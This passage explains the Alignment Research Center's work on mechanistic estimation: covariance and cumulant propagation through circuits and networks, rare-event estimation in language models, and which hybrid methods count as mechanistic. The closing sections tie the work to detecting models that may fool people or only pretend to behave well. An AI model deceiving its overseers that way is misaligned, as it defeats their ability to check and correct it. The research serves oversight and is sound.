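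Some elaborate deductive arguments do even worse. Wu describes an attempt to count the valid Sudoku grids. A completed grid has 81 cells, and each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine 3 × 3 boxes must contain every digit from 1 to 9. There are 9⁸¹ ways to fill the cells. A randomly filled row contains every digit with probability 9!/9⁹, or about 0.0009, and the same is true of a column or a box. If we treat all 27 requirements as independent, the expected number of valid grids is

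9⁸¹ × (9!/9⁹)²⁷ ≈ 0.00003.

Wu calls this "a horrible estimate" but still a deductive one.

A better estimate starts with the (9!)⁹ grids in which every box is correct. Each row consists of three groups of three different digits, one group from each box, and contains all nine digits with probability 9!/504³, or about 0.0028. The same holds for each column. Treating the 18 rows and columns as independent gives 15,218 valid grids. The true number is about 7 × 10²¹.

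Wu attributes the remaining error to correlations between rows and columns, but much of it comes from correlations among the rows. Consider three rows that pass through the same three boxes. Each digit appears in them exactly three times, once in each box. If two of the rows each contain every digit, the third must as well, so the calculation shouldn't have included a factor for it. The same applies to one column in every three. Leaving out those six factors of 0.0028 raises the estimate to about 3 × 10¹⁹, which is still more than 200 times too low.

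## Methods that pass, step by step

*Competing with sampling*, by Neyman and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), lists several methods that ARC accepts as mechanistic: mean propagation, covariance propagation, cumulant propagation, and a wider family called deduction-projection estimators, the subject of Gabriel Wu's thesis. Each method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and works towards the output, updating a summary of the likely values at every step. The methods differ mainly in how much the summary includes.

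### Mean propagation

Mean propagation keeps one number for each step of a computation, an estimate of that step's average value. Christiano and colleagues give two main rules for circuits that add and multiply. For a sum, the method adds the means, which is always exact. For a product, it multiplies the means, which is exact only if the factors are uncorrelated.

For bits, AND is the same as multiplication. The second rule therefore gives 1/16 for the circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), half the true value of 1/8, because it ignores that both inner ANDs depend on x₂.

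Mean propagation passes ARC's test because it never runs the circuit, but its errors can be worse than this. Christiano and colleagues describe a circuit that outputs 1 when exactly one of two AND gates does. Each AND gate outputs 1 with probability 3/8. Mean propagation treats the gates as independent, so it estimates the circuit's probability of outputting 1 as 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8, or about 0.47. But the gates share an input and usually give the same output, and the true probability is 0.25. The method also estimates the mean of z² as 0 when z is a standard normal variable (mean 0, variance 1), although the true mean is 1, because it multiplies z by itself as if the two factors were independent.

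### Covariance propagation

The covariance of two quantities is the mean of their product minus the product of their means. An estimator that knows it can get the mean of a product exactly:

E[XY] = E[X] E[Y] + Cov(X, Y).

The estimator then needs the covariance of that product with every other quantity Z, which depends on how X, Y and Z interact. Christiano and colleagues use the rule

Cov(XY, Z) ≈ Cov(X, Z) E[Y] + Cov(Y, Z) E[X],

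which would be exact if the three were jointly Gaussian (normally distributed together). They choose the Gaussian because it has the maximum entropy for a given set of covariances, meaning roughly that it assumes the least beyond them. If the real distribution differs, nothing in the covariances indicates in which direction.

Let a be the left bracket of the three-bit circuit and b the right one, each with a mean of 1/4. Each bit has a variance of 1/4.

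1. Cov(a, x₂) = E[x₁] × Var(x₂) = 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8.
2. Cov(a, x₃) = 0, because a does not involve x₃.
3. Cov(a, b) = Cov(a, x₂) × E[x₃] + Cov(a, x₃) × E[x₂] = 1/8 × 1/2 + 0 = 1/16.
4. E[ab] = 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/16 = 1/8.

The estimate is now exact. Bits are far from Gaussian, but the rule happens to hold here because x₁ and x₃ are independent of everything else they multiply.

The method finds the shared x₂ by applying its rules to the circuit's definition, without anyone having to point it out. Measuring the covariance of the two brackets on 1,000 random inputs would give about the same figure, but that estimate would fail the test.

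A circuit with a million gates has about half a trillion pairs of gates, so Christiano and colleagues also describe a sparse version. Its advice, π, is a list of pairs to track, and the estimator treats every other covariance as zero. For the three-bit circuit, it would be enough to track the variance of x₂ and the covariances of a with x₂ and with b.

Sparse advice can lead to impossible estimates. Suppose that X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and that the estimator is given Cov(X, Y) = Cov(Y, Z) = 0.9 but has no value for Cov(X, Z). If it fills in zero, its estimate for the mean of (X − 2Y + Z)² is 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, although a square can't have a negative mean. Christiano and colleagues regard this as a serious defect, but filling in zero isn't an inductive step.

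### A network worked by hand

The same approach works for neural networks, with an extra rule for the activation function. Take a network with one input x, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), output = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1).

The true mean is easy to find because h₁ + h₂ is |x|. Let p be the standard normal density and Φ(t) the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The mean of ReLU(|x| − 1) is 2 × [p(1) − (1 − Φ(1))] = 2 × (0.2420 − 0.1587), or about 0.167.

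A propagation method goes through the layers instead. Gabriel Wu gives the formula it needs: if z is Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s, the mean of ReLU(z) is

m Φ(m/s) + s p(m/s).

Suppose first that the estimator tracks only means and variances.

1. Both x and −x have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so h₁ and h₂ each have mean p(0) = 0.3989.
2. The mean square of each is 0.5, so each has variance 0.5 − 0.3989² = 0.3408.
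3. Let z = h₁ + h₂ − 1. Its mean is 0.3989 + 0.3989 − 1 = −0.2021.
4. If h₁ and h₂ are uncorrelated, z has variance 0.3408 + 0.3408 = 0.6817 (before rounding) and standard deviation 0.8256.
5. If z is also Gaussian, m/s is −0.2448, and the mean output is −0.2021 × 0.4033 + 0.8256 × 0.3872 = 0.238.

This is over 40% too high, because h₁ and h₂ are strongly related. Whenever one is positive, the other is zero, so their product is always zero and their covariance is 0 − 0.3989² = −0.1592. The variance of a sum includes twice the covariance, so the variance of z drops to 0.3634 and its standard deviation to 0.6028. Repeating the last step gives

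−0.2021 × 0.3687 + 0.6028 × 0.3771 = 0.153,

which is about 8% too low. Neither calculation used the output for any particular x, so both pass the test.

The covariance was easy to find here because the product is always zero. For most pairs of units, it depends on the joint distribution function of two correlated normal variables, which has no closed form. Wu describes how to avoid this function by applying the ReLUs one at a time and replacing the result with a Gaussian after each. Wu expects this to be less accurate, and it is in our network, where the covariance comes out at −0.25 and the estimated mean is only 0.088.

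### Deduction and projection

Each calculation above alternates between what Wu calls deduction steps and projection steps. A deduction step works out the next state of the computation exactly. A projection step replaces that state with a simpler approximation to keep the calculation manageable. A method of this kind is a deduction-projection estimator if it would give the exact answer without its projection steps.

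For covariance propagation, the state is a probability distribution and the simpler approximations are Gaussians. The true distribution of (h₁, h₂) lies along two lines, since one of the values is always zero. Projection replaces it with a Gaussian that has the same means and covariances but also gives probability to points where both values are positive and points where one is negative. This Gaussian is the closest to the true distribution by a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

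This helps locate the error. The figure of 0.153 is inexact only because the projection discarded the shape of the distribution. A researcher who wants a better estimate can use a richer family of approximations, such as mixtures of Gaussians.

An estimator of this kind takes no separate advice string. Wu suggests that either the advice has disappeared, because its insights are already part of the algorithm, or the advice is the choice of what to keep at each projection.

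Wu calls the definition informal. It requires a projection to replace the state with a "deductive approximation" but doesn't explain "deductive", so a reader needs to know what that word means before applying the definition.

### Cumulants and Hermite expansions

Cumulant propagation keeps more of the distribution's shape, which it describes with a series of statistics called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. A third-order cumulant, κ(X, Y, Z), is the part of E[XYZ] that the means and covariances don't account for. For a single quantity, it measures how lopsided the distribution is.

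Covariance propagation in effect assumes that all cumulants above the second order are zero, as they are for a Gaussian. Cumulant propagation tracks cumulants up to some order K and presumes that the rest are zero. Christiano and colleagues treat this as a generalisation of the presumption of independence, because a cumulant that involves only two independent quantities is zero.

The activation function needs separate treatment, and Wu and colleagues use a Hermite expansion. This writes the function as a sum of polynomials (1, t, t² − 1, t³ − 3t and so on) that are uncorrelated with each other when t is a standard normal variable. If c₁, c₂, … are the coefficients for one unit and d₁, d₂, … those for another, and the inputs to the two units have covariance C, the covariance of their outputs is

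c₁d₁C + c₂d₂C²/2! + c₃d₃C³/3! + …

when the inputs are jointly Gaussian. In our network, C = −1 and both units have the coefficients 0.5, 0.3989, 0, −0.3989 and so on. The first term alone gives −0.25. Adding the second gives −0.170, and the fourth brings it to −0.164, on the way to the exact −0.1592.

In the expansion, a third-order cumulant κ₃ also changes the mean, by c₃κ₃/3!. The distribution of |x| has a long right tail, and its third cumulant κ₃ is 0.2180. The output unit's third coefficient c₃ is 0.3480. The correction is therefore 0.3480 × 0.2180/6 = 0.0126, which raises the estimate from 0.1528 to 0.1655.

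The table compares the estimates with sampling. A single random run of this network has a variance of about 0.123, which determines how many runs sampling needs to match the typical error of the estimates.

| What the estimator tracks | Estimate | Random runs for the same typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Means and variances | 0.238 | About 24 |
| Also the covariance, from the first Hermite term only | 0.088 | About 20 |
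| Also the covariance, exactly | 0.153 | About 640 |
| Also the third cumulant | 0.1655 | About 90,000 |
| True mean | 0.1666 | |

All four estimates pass the test, but two dozen random runs would do as well as either of the first two. The second row shows that including more structure can make an estimate worse if the estimator handles that structure crudely.

### Wide random networks

Wu and colleagues (2026) take cumulant propagation much further. Their networks have n inputs, n outputs and L hidden layers of n units each. The inputs are independent standard normal variables, and the weights are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a standard way to initialize a network before training. The estimator receives the weights of one particular network and must estimate that network's mean output over all inputs. The researchers then average the squared error over many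 random networks.

At each layer, the algorithm carries the cumulants through the weight matrix exactly and through the activation function approximately, using a shortened Hermite expansion. For K = 2, it uses only the first Hermite term for the covariance C of two different units. That was a poor approximation in our two-unit network, where C was −1. In a wide random network, C is typically about 1/√n, or 1/16 when n = 256, so the terms in C² and above are small.

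A unit's own variance does not shrink as the network gets wider, so the same shortcut would fail there, giving 0.25 for h₁ instead of 0.3408. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate the variances separately and exactly for a Gaussian input, and do something similar at higher orders. When K is odd, they also track one extra number from the next order up, which for K = 1 is the sum of all the variances. In their tests, the error of an algorithm without these two adjustments no longer fell as the width increased.

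The paper has two main theorems. Both hold the number of layers fixed and assume that the activation functions are polynomials.

- Theorem 5.1 says that an estimator can achieve a mean squared error of O(ε²) in time O(n²/ε²), as long as ε shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n. This matches sampling, which needs about 1/ε² runs at about n² operations each.
- Theorem 5.2 says that if ε² is at most of order 1/n², the time can be cut to O(n/ε²). This is faster than sampling by a factor of n, the width of the network.

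The running times follow from the choice of K. Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error of about 1/nᴷ and takes about nᴷ⁺¹ operations. The estimator uses the smallest K for which 1/nᴷ is at most ε². Since K − 1 is too small, nᴷ⁻¹ is less than 1/ε², and multiplying by n² shows that nᴷ⁺¹ is less than n²/ε². For the second theorem, Wu and colleagues store the largest table of cumulants in a factorised form, which saves another factor of n when K is 3 or more.

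These guarantees hold for averages over random weights, up to constant factors, in the limit of large width. They don't cover a particular network or a width of 256. They also don't strictly cover ReLU, which isn't a polynomial, though Wu and colleagues believe they could extend the proofs.

The experiments used ReLU networks with 2 to 12 hidden layers and widths from 4 to 256. To find the true means, the researchers ran each network on 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) random inputs. They used those samples to grade the estimates. The estimators had no access to the samples, so the sampling doesn't affect whether the method is mechanistic.

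| Hidden layers at width 256 | Best versions compared with sampling at equal computation |
|---|---|
| 2 | Mean squared error about 1,000 times lower |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times lower |
| 8 | Worse than sampling once K reaches 4 |

With four hidden layers, the advantage held across seven orders of magnitude of compute. According to the paper's formulas, the K = 1 version takes less computation than two runs of such a network, and the K = 2 version takes about as much as 730 runs. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random sampling, improved on it by a factor of only about 1 to 10.

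Wu and colleagues measured computation by counting arithmetic operations, excluding redundant ones that a better program would avoid. The advantage is smaller when measured by running time. The new algorithms are still faster than sampling on networks with two hidden layers, but they are often slower on deeper ones, largely because a small share of the operations runs in inefficient code.

The method easily passes the five-step test because the list of measured cases is empty for the network and for every object the algorithm derives from it.

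### Rare events and training

The same algorithm can estimate small probabilities. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that is 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the mean output became the probability of exceeding 3. They tested networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, counting the new function as one of them, and set K to 3. The computation took about as much compute as 5,695 random runs.

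That many runs are of little use for estimating probabilities much below 1 in 5,695. Most batches contain no example of the event, and a batch that does contain one gives a large overestimate, so guessing zero is more accurate on average. Cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller, around two in a million. It was more accurate than all the alternatives until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,695. Below that, no method did much better than guessing zero.

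One of the alternatives measures the mean, variance and third cumulant of the final unit's input by sampling, then uses a Hermite expansion to get the probability. It fails the working test because it samples the cumulants. Cumulant propagation has the same last step but calculates the cumulants from the weights. It was more accurate than the sampling method, which came second.

Wu and colleagues also tried using their estimates to train a network. They took a random "teacher" network with hidden layers of width 16 and trained a "student" of width 8 to imitate it. The quantity to minimise was the mean squared difference between their outputs, A and B, which is

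(E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

Covariance propagation can estimate every term if it treats the two networks as one network that receives the same input twice. The researchers adjusted the student's weights 256 times to reduce this estimate. For comparison, they trained another student the ordinary way, on 36 random inputs per step, which took about the same amount of computation.

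Both students learned, but the one trained the ordinary way stayed slightly ahead. One possible reason is that the accuracy guarantees apply only to random weights, and training makes the weights less random. Another is that errors from random batches differ from step to step and partly cancel out. The mechanistic estimate has no random error, but it has a bias, which may push the student in the same wrong direction at every step.

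### Where the guarantees stop

Depth is one limit on the method's accuracy. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, and their measurements roughly agree. Doubling the number of layers would then multiply the error by 16 when K = 4, whereas the accuracy of sampling doesn't depend on depth. Wu and colleagues also don't know how to match sampling for narrow networks as the permitted error goes to zero. In narrow, deep networks, tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse.

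The restriction to random weights is more serious, because training can make some of the cumulants that the algorithm drops important. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) suspects that advice, updated at each training step, could identify them. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC's summary of the paper, compares the project to a proof by induction, in which random networks are the base case and the updates would be the inductive step. ARC expects the inductive step to be much harder. It has also launched a public contest to improve the algorithms for random networks.

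### Half-spaces and random products

The polynomial method keeps a simplified function instead of a simplified distribution. ARC developed it for a geometry problem. Each of k random directions v₁, …, v_k in n-dimensional space defines a half-space, the set of points x for which v_t · x is at least zero. The problem is to estimate the probability that a random x lies in all k half-spaces, which is also the probability that all k units in a one-layer ReLU network are active.

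Let h_t(x) be 1 if x is in the half-space for v_t and 0 otherwise. The answer is the mean of the product h₁h₂…h_k. As Neyman and colleagues describe it, the estimator goes through the factors in order:

1. Start with the constant function 1.
2. Multiply the current polynomial by the next h_t.
3. Replace the result with the closest polynomial of degree at most d, as measured by mean squared error.
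4. After the last factor, calculate the mean of the final polynomial exactly.

The degree d is the largest whole number for which nᵈ is at most 1/ε². With 100 dimensions and time for 10,000 samples, d is 2.

Two half-spaces are enough to see the method at work. Let v₁ and v₂ have length 1 and be 60 degrees apart, so that v₁ · v₂ = 0.5, and let x be a standard normal vector. With d = 1, the closest polynomial to h₁ is 0.5 + 0.3989 (v₁ · x). Multiplying it by h₂ and taking the mean gives

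0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3989² × 0.5 = 0.3296.

The true probability is 1/3, and assuming independence would give 1/4. The linear term accounts for most of the overlap between the two half-spaces, and computing it did not require checking whether any particular x lies in either of them.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the approach to other problems that require averaging a random product. One is counting the solutions of a random logical formula whose clauses must all hold, where each clause joins three variables or their negations with OR. Another is computing the permanent of a random matrix. This means choosing one entry from each row, with no two in the same column, multiplying them, and adding up the products for all such choices.

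The multiplication step stays the same, but the projection needs a different rule for what to keep. Let g be the product so far and f the product of the remaining factors. The projection must replace g with a simpler function g̃ such that the mean of f × g̃ is close to the mean of f × g. The distribution of the factors is known, so the estimator can work out in advance which components of g are likely to matter once f multiplies them, then keep those and drop the rest.

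This works when the problem has enough symmetry for the estimator to find the important components quickly. ARC reports that its methods roughly match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors, for half-spaces and random formulas. The methods are further behind for permanents of matrices with entries 0 and 1. Neyman and colleagues had no general solution for half-spaces whose directions are drawn from an arbitrary normal distribution or chosen by a learning algorithm.

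### Could the accepted methods serve as a definition?

These methods all start from an exactly specified input distribution and follow the computation in order. They derive each new summary from the last one and the definition of the next step. Where the summary leaves something out, they use a default, such as zero for a missing cumulant. They never revise the summary based on the network's observed behavior.

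A list of such methods would be useful as a sufficient condition. The code for cumulant propagation is public, and the paper gives pseudocode for K = 1 and K = 2. An outsider could compare a new program with the published code or pseudocode and conclude that the program passes, without judging what counts as induction.

The common pattern is less useful as a definition, because it doesn't exclude sampling. Suppose an estimator for the half-space problem stores its current function as a table of values at 1,000 random points, multiplies the table by each h_t in turn, and then averages the entries. It follows the same order of steps as the polynomial method, but it is ordinary sampling with 1,000 points. ARC rules it out by requiring the simplified function to be "mechanistic", and gives values at random points as an example of what it doesn't want. Wu's general definition rules it out with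 the word "deductive". Each description of the family therefore relies on the idea it would have to define.

A stricter definition could require the summary to consist of particular statistics, such as cumulants or polynomial coefficients, that the estimator computes from formulas. That would exclude the table, but also some estimators that ARC accepts. The mechanistic estimator for the Liouville function evaluates individual numbers, and the one for the circuit that depends on ten bits runs the circuit on all 1,024 settings of those bits, so neither propagates a distribution. One of ARC's methods for random formulas, by Winer, relies on simulated random walks.

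A method on the list can still contain a doubtful step. Wu and colleagues also tested networks with two smoother activation functions, GELU and tanh, for which they had to approximate some one-dimensional integrals using a weighted sum of a function's values at 100 fixed points. In a footnote, they say that this is arguably not "sample-free" and so not mechanistic, and they leave the question open. If the list included cumulant propagation by name, those versions would pass too, although Wu and colleagues are unsure whether they should.

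## Cases where the verdict is hard

Some methods use both samples and structure, and some quantities depend on facts that can only come from data. ARC has published verdicts on a few of these cases. For the others, readers have to apply Winer's rule without knowing whether ARC would agree.

### Samples combined with structure

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) ran the language-model tests in which importance sampling beat the methods that used the model's internals. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or Spanish words. For each model and kind of input, they chose 256 target tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model scored highest on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs, according to about 4.3 billion random runs. Each method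 could use only 65,536 runs.

Two of the methods are forms of importance sampling. If such a method makes an input 1,000 times more common, it counts each success on that input as a thousandth of a success. Both methods choose their inputs using gradients, which show how the target's score responds to each input token.

The other two were what Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation. These methods fit a distribution to the model's activations or scores and use it to estimate events too rare to appear in the sample. The better of the two, quadratic logit decomposition, works like this:

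1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the activations just before the final matrix, which converts them into a score for every token.
2. Rescale the activations so that no two coordinates are correlated in the sample.
3. Split each activation into a part, a, along one direction that favours the target token, and a remainder, b.
4. Combine every a with every b to make n² synthetic activations, and return the fraction that give the target the highest score.

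With 65,536 runs there are about 4.3 billion combinations, which is enough to detect a probability of one in a billion. A sorting trick lets the program count the successes in roughly the time it takes to process n items.

Suppose a and b are single numbers, and four runs give the pairs (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3). The target wins when a + b is at least 5, which happens in none of the four runs. Pairing each a with each b gives 16 combinations, and only 3 + 3 is large enough, so the estimate is 1/16. But although a and b are uncorrelated in this sample, they are not independent, because one is always zero when the other isn't. If the model never produces any other pairs, the true probability is zero.

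Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found a similar bias when they retested the method on the same models. The method's estimates were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. They point out that rescaling removes correlation but not other kinds of dependence.

The case for calling this method mechanistic is that its advantage comes from the presumption of independence. Wu and Hilton describe it as an early proof of concept for deductive estimates. It also uses some of the model's actual structure, since the final matrix determines which activations make the target the model's top output.

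The case against it is that the values of a and b come from random runs, and the method doesn't explain how the earlier layers produce them. Each recorded a appears in n of the n² combinations, so one run determines a in 1/n of them, as in ordinary sampling. Measuring cumulants by sampling and then applying a Hermite expansion fails the working test for the same reason.

ARC has not published a verdict on quadratic logit decomposition. Wu and colleagues say the 2024 paper studied both mechanistic and non-mechanistic methods, but do not say which were which. When an audience member asked Hilton how quadratic logit decomposition was white-box (based on the model's internals), he replied that it worked on the final hidden layer, and that the split between white-box and black-box was "a little bit arbitrary". He hoped later methods would make much more use of the intermediate layers.

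Winer's rule suggests the method fails. Combining the parts would be acceptable if the estimator derived the distributions of a and b from the weights, but it assumes that 65,536 observed values are typical.

Importance sampling is an easier case, because Hilton counts it as sampling. It uses gradients, but only to help decide which inputs to try. Wu and Hilton remain interested in alternatives because importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the rare event. They give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit string. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash, but treating the output as random immediately gives that hash's probability as about 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

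Parulekar and Liu propose their own method, which fits a heavy-tailed distribution to sampled activations and then estimates the probability of the rare event through a series of thresholds. If a tenth of the synthetic activations that reach each threshold also reach the next, six steps give an estimate of one in a million. ARC hasn't commented on this method either, but it appears to break Winer's rule twice. The distribution is fitted to observed activations, and the fraction that passes each threshold is estimated from a random sample of that constructed distribution.

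### Constants tuned to fit the answers

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q against the true probability p with the formula

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

known as the Itakura–Saito loss. An estimate ten times too low scores about 6.7, one ten times too high scores about 1.4, and a perfect one scores 0. An estimate of zero has no finite score, and many of the methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each estimate x with axᶜ + b and chose a, b and c to minimise the loss. They fitted these constants separately for each method and kind of input, using the true probabilities of 255 tokens to adjust the estimate for the remaining one.

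Wu and Hilton ranked the methods after this adjustment. The simplest one, which fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, was barely better than always guessing the best constant.

Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would have the true probabilities in a real application, because the estimator is supposed to find them. They designed a different loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalise underestimates. When the loss penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When it penalised underestimates heavily, quadratic logit decomposition beat their method, because its overestimates avoided the largest penalties.

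Wu and Hilton used the constants to compare methods, which is a reasonable use of known answers. The verdict is harder if the constants become part of an estimator. Suppose a method's estimates are three times too high for 255 tokens, so the program divides its estimate for the next token by three. This step is inductive, because it isn't based on a known cause of the error or a reason why the next token should share it.

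A tuned constant may differ only slightly from a derived one, as in the two-unit network from the discussion of cumulant propagation. There, a correction of c₃κ₃ multiplied by 1/6 brought the estimate to within about 0.001 of the true mean. Replacing 1/6 with 0.182 makes the estimate correct to four decimal places. The 1/6 comes from the theory of Hermite expansions, but the 0.182 comes from the measured answer and has no justification for any other network.

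Choosing an algorithm's settings after seeing what worked is different from fitting a multiplier to measured outputs, because a fitted multiplier makes the estimate itself depend on those outputs. Wu and colleagues, for example, treated K, the highest order of cumulant to track, as an adjustable setting in their experiments. Each value of K gives an estimate that follows from the weights, so comparing the results with the true means affects only which estimate a researcher trusts.

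ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* express a preference but give no verdict. They list fine-tuned constants and heavy use of sampling among the features that make a method less interesting to ARC's judges. Under Winer's rule, a constant fitted to outputs should fail unless someone can derive it independently. Tuning it on other random networks wouldn't help, because the researcher would still be assuming that the next network resembles the ones already tested.

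### Fixed points and smoothness

A regular grid of inputs would pass the quick check for random or pseudorandom sampling because it needs no random numbers. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods also choose their points by a rule, so they would pass too, unless they include a random adjustment.

ARC nevertheless treats quasi-Monte Carlo as sampling. Wu and colleagues used it as a baseline for their mechanistic method and called it "Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling". In *Compute-Aware Randomized QMC for Deep ReLU Mean Estimation*, Kiraz (2026) also describes an estimator as sampling-based when it uses 20,000 quasi-Monte Carlo points. Kiraz wrote the paper for a public contest, and ARC explained "mechanistic" in the contest announcement as avoiding black-box sampling entirely. The five-step test gives the same result, because averaging over N points makes each point count for 1/N of the input space, whether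 or not the program chose it at random.

A proof that the function is smooth might change the verdict. ARC has not published an opinion on this, but its test suggests an answer. Suppose a network has one input, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and we can prove from its weights that the output never changes more than twice as fast as the input. We divide the range into 100 equal intervals and run the network at the midpoint of each. Inputs in an interval lie on average 1/400 from its midpoint, so the average output over the interval differs from the output at the midpoint by at most 2/400. The average of the 100 outputs is therefore within 0.005 of the network's true average output.

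This calculation should pass because the weights explain why unmeasured outputs must be close to measured ones. The advice about ten relevant bits similarly explained why other inputs had to give the same output.

However, the proof only justifies trusting the estimate to the accuracy it guarantees. If the weights allowed a rate of change of 2,000, the same grid would guarantee only that the error is no larger than 5. A researcher who still trusted the estimate to within 0.005 would be assuming that the 100 points were typical. The same problem arises if the researcher estimates the maximum rate of change by comparing neighbouring points, because the function could change faster elsewhere.

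Such proofs are unlikely to help with large networks. A grid with only two values for each of 256 inputs has 2²⁵⁶ points, or about 10⁷⁷. Quasi-Monte Carlo needs far fewer points. Its standard guarantee, the Koksma–Hlawka inequality, says the error is at most the unevenness of the points multiplied by a measure of how much the function varies. But that measure can be infinite for a ReLU network with several inputs, in which case the inequality gives no useful bound. Without another proof, a claim that quasi-Monte Carlo is accurate on such a network depends on tests.

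The case that Wu and colleagues left open, the 100-point integrals for GELU and tanh, is more promising. The functions are known and have only one variable, so a proven bound on the error of those integrals would justify the step.

### Advice that the estimator cannot check

An estimator may receive advice that is true but impossible to verify in the time available. In an appendix to *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center considers a training algorithm that tries many random sets of weights and keeps an unlucky one, whose average output is much larger than its structure would suggest. An explaining algorithm that has access to the search can record that the weights are unlucky but can't give a short proof, so the estimator has to use the claim without verifying it.

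For example, suppose the training algorithm examines a million random circuits whose output depends on only ten bits, and keeps the one with the highest average output. That average is usually about 4.9 standard deviations above 0.5, or roughly 0.576. An estimator that accounts for the search should therefore start from 0.576 instead of 0.5, even though the finished circuit contains no record of how it was chosen.

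Neyman and colleagues accept such advice for two reasons. First, the "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle already requires the estimates to be accurate on average over the randomness of training, which gives a guarantee without checking individual claims. Second, cases like the unlucky weights have no short, checkable explanation. Neyman and colleagues even allow advice saying that an all-knowing oracle chose the weights to be as misleading as possible, if that is what happened.

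This refines their earlier rule that advice should describe structure and leave out randomness. Advice should still leave out odd features that arose by accident, but it should include those that the training process selected.

Neyman and colleagues also consider requiring the estimator to verify its advice. They would then allow it |θ| times as much time, where |θ| is the length of the parameter list, to compensate for an adversary who can search all parameter strings of that length for an exceptionally unlucky one. For the network with 328,000 weights, a limit of 10,000 runs would grow to more than three billion. They like this version less, partly because they don't expect the extra computation to be feasible.

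Their verdict leaves a gap because every version of the principle applies the word "mechanistic" to the estimator, not to the algorithm that writes the advice. That algorithm could run the network on random inputs during training, measure thousands of covariances and put them in π. The estimator would then use them without sampling anything itself. Winer's rule should exclude this because it covers "any object", but to apply it, a reader would have to find out where each item of advice came from.

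Even the unlucky weights raise this question. To find them, the training algorithm must compare the average outputs of many candidates, and it may estimate those averages by sampling. Advice that the weights were selected by this comparison describes the training process and seems acceptable. Advice that includes their measured average would supply an estimate obtained by sampling. Neyman and colleagues don't discuss the difference.

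### Inputs from the real world

All the cases so far assume that the researcher knows the exact distribution of inputs, but nobody knows it for a deployed language model. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from the Alignment Research Center, Winer says that no mechanistic calculation can reveal how often people ask for homework help and how often for relationship advice, so someone has to count the requests. Winer admits that the idea of a mechanistic estimate is even more confusing here than elsewhere.

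Winer allows researchers to estimate the input distribution from observed inputs, but they must then derive the model's behaviour on that distribution from its weights rather than by sampling the model. Training has heavily optimised the model's parameters to look good to people, and possibly to fool them. Nature has not gone through any such process, so black-box methods are safe for learning about it.

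The simplest example has a single input x, which follows a normal distribution with a known variance and an unknown mean. The researcher has T observed values of x and wants the average output of the model f. To estimate it by sampling, the researcher would run f on each value and average the results. Winer instead uses the values to estimate the mean of x, then calculates the average of f over the resulting distribution. Both methods have a mean squared error proportional to 1/T, but Winer's error is smaller.

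The size of the improvement depends on f. The table shows two functions when the variance is 1, the true mean is 0 (which the researcher doesn't know) and T is 100.

| Quantity to estimate | True value | Typical error from running f on the values | Typical error from inferring the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of max(2x, 0) | 0.798 | 0.117 | 0.100 |
| Probability that x exceeds 3 | 0.00135 | 0.0037 | 0.0004 |

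For the rare event, the sampling error is almost three times as large as the probability, because most sets of 100 values contain none above 3. The other method uses all 100 values to locate the distribution, then calculates how much of it lies above 3.

This calculation assumes the distribution is normal. Values from a distribution with the same mean and variance but heavier tails could exceed 3 much more often, and a sample of 100 might not reveal the difference. Winer says a method of this kind probably needs at least some prior assumptions about the input distribution. Wu and colleagues list inputs known only through examples as an open problem for their methods.

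David Matolcsi, a former theoretical researcher at ARC, gives a more realistic example. Suppose an analysis shows that a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and that each property appears in two of 10,000 observed prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together with probability (2/10,000)³, or 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always occur together, the probability is 25 million times higher. The true probability depends on the people who write the prompts, so even a perfect analysis of the weights would not reveal it.

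The boundary between nature and the model can also be unclear. Winer's argument depends on the assumption that nature was not optimised to deceive, but some prompts come from people trying to make the model misbehave, and others may come from AI systems. The model can also influence its own inputs, for instance if its answers determine which users return. ARC has published no verdict on such cases, and Winer's reason for trusting samples of nature applies to them only weakly.

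### Which facts may go unexplained

Matolcsi raised a more basic problem in 2025. ARC hoped to explain every phenomenon it observed in a neural network, but some phenomena have causes outside the network. When OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama", the full explanation includes the 2008 election and the history that led to it, but the weights contain only the result. Matolcsi called this an empirical regularity, a brute fact about the training data that an explanation of the network can't and shouldn't explain further.

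If an explanation may contain brute facts, there must be a limit on which ones it can include. A researcher might observe that a model behaves well whenever a prompt asks it to, and call that another regularity in the data. That explanation would be useless for safety, because a model only pretending to behave well would produce the same observation. Matolcsi asked how to distinguish the "Obama" example from a fact that could conceal deception.

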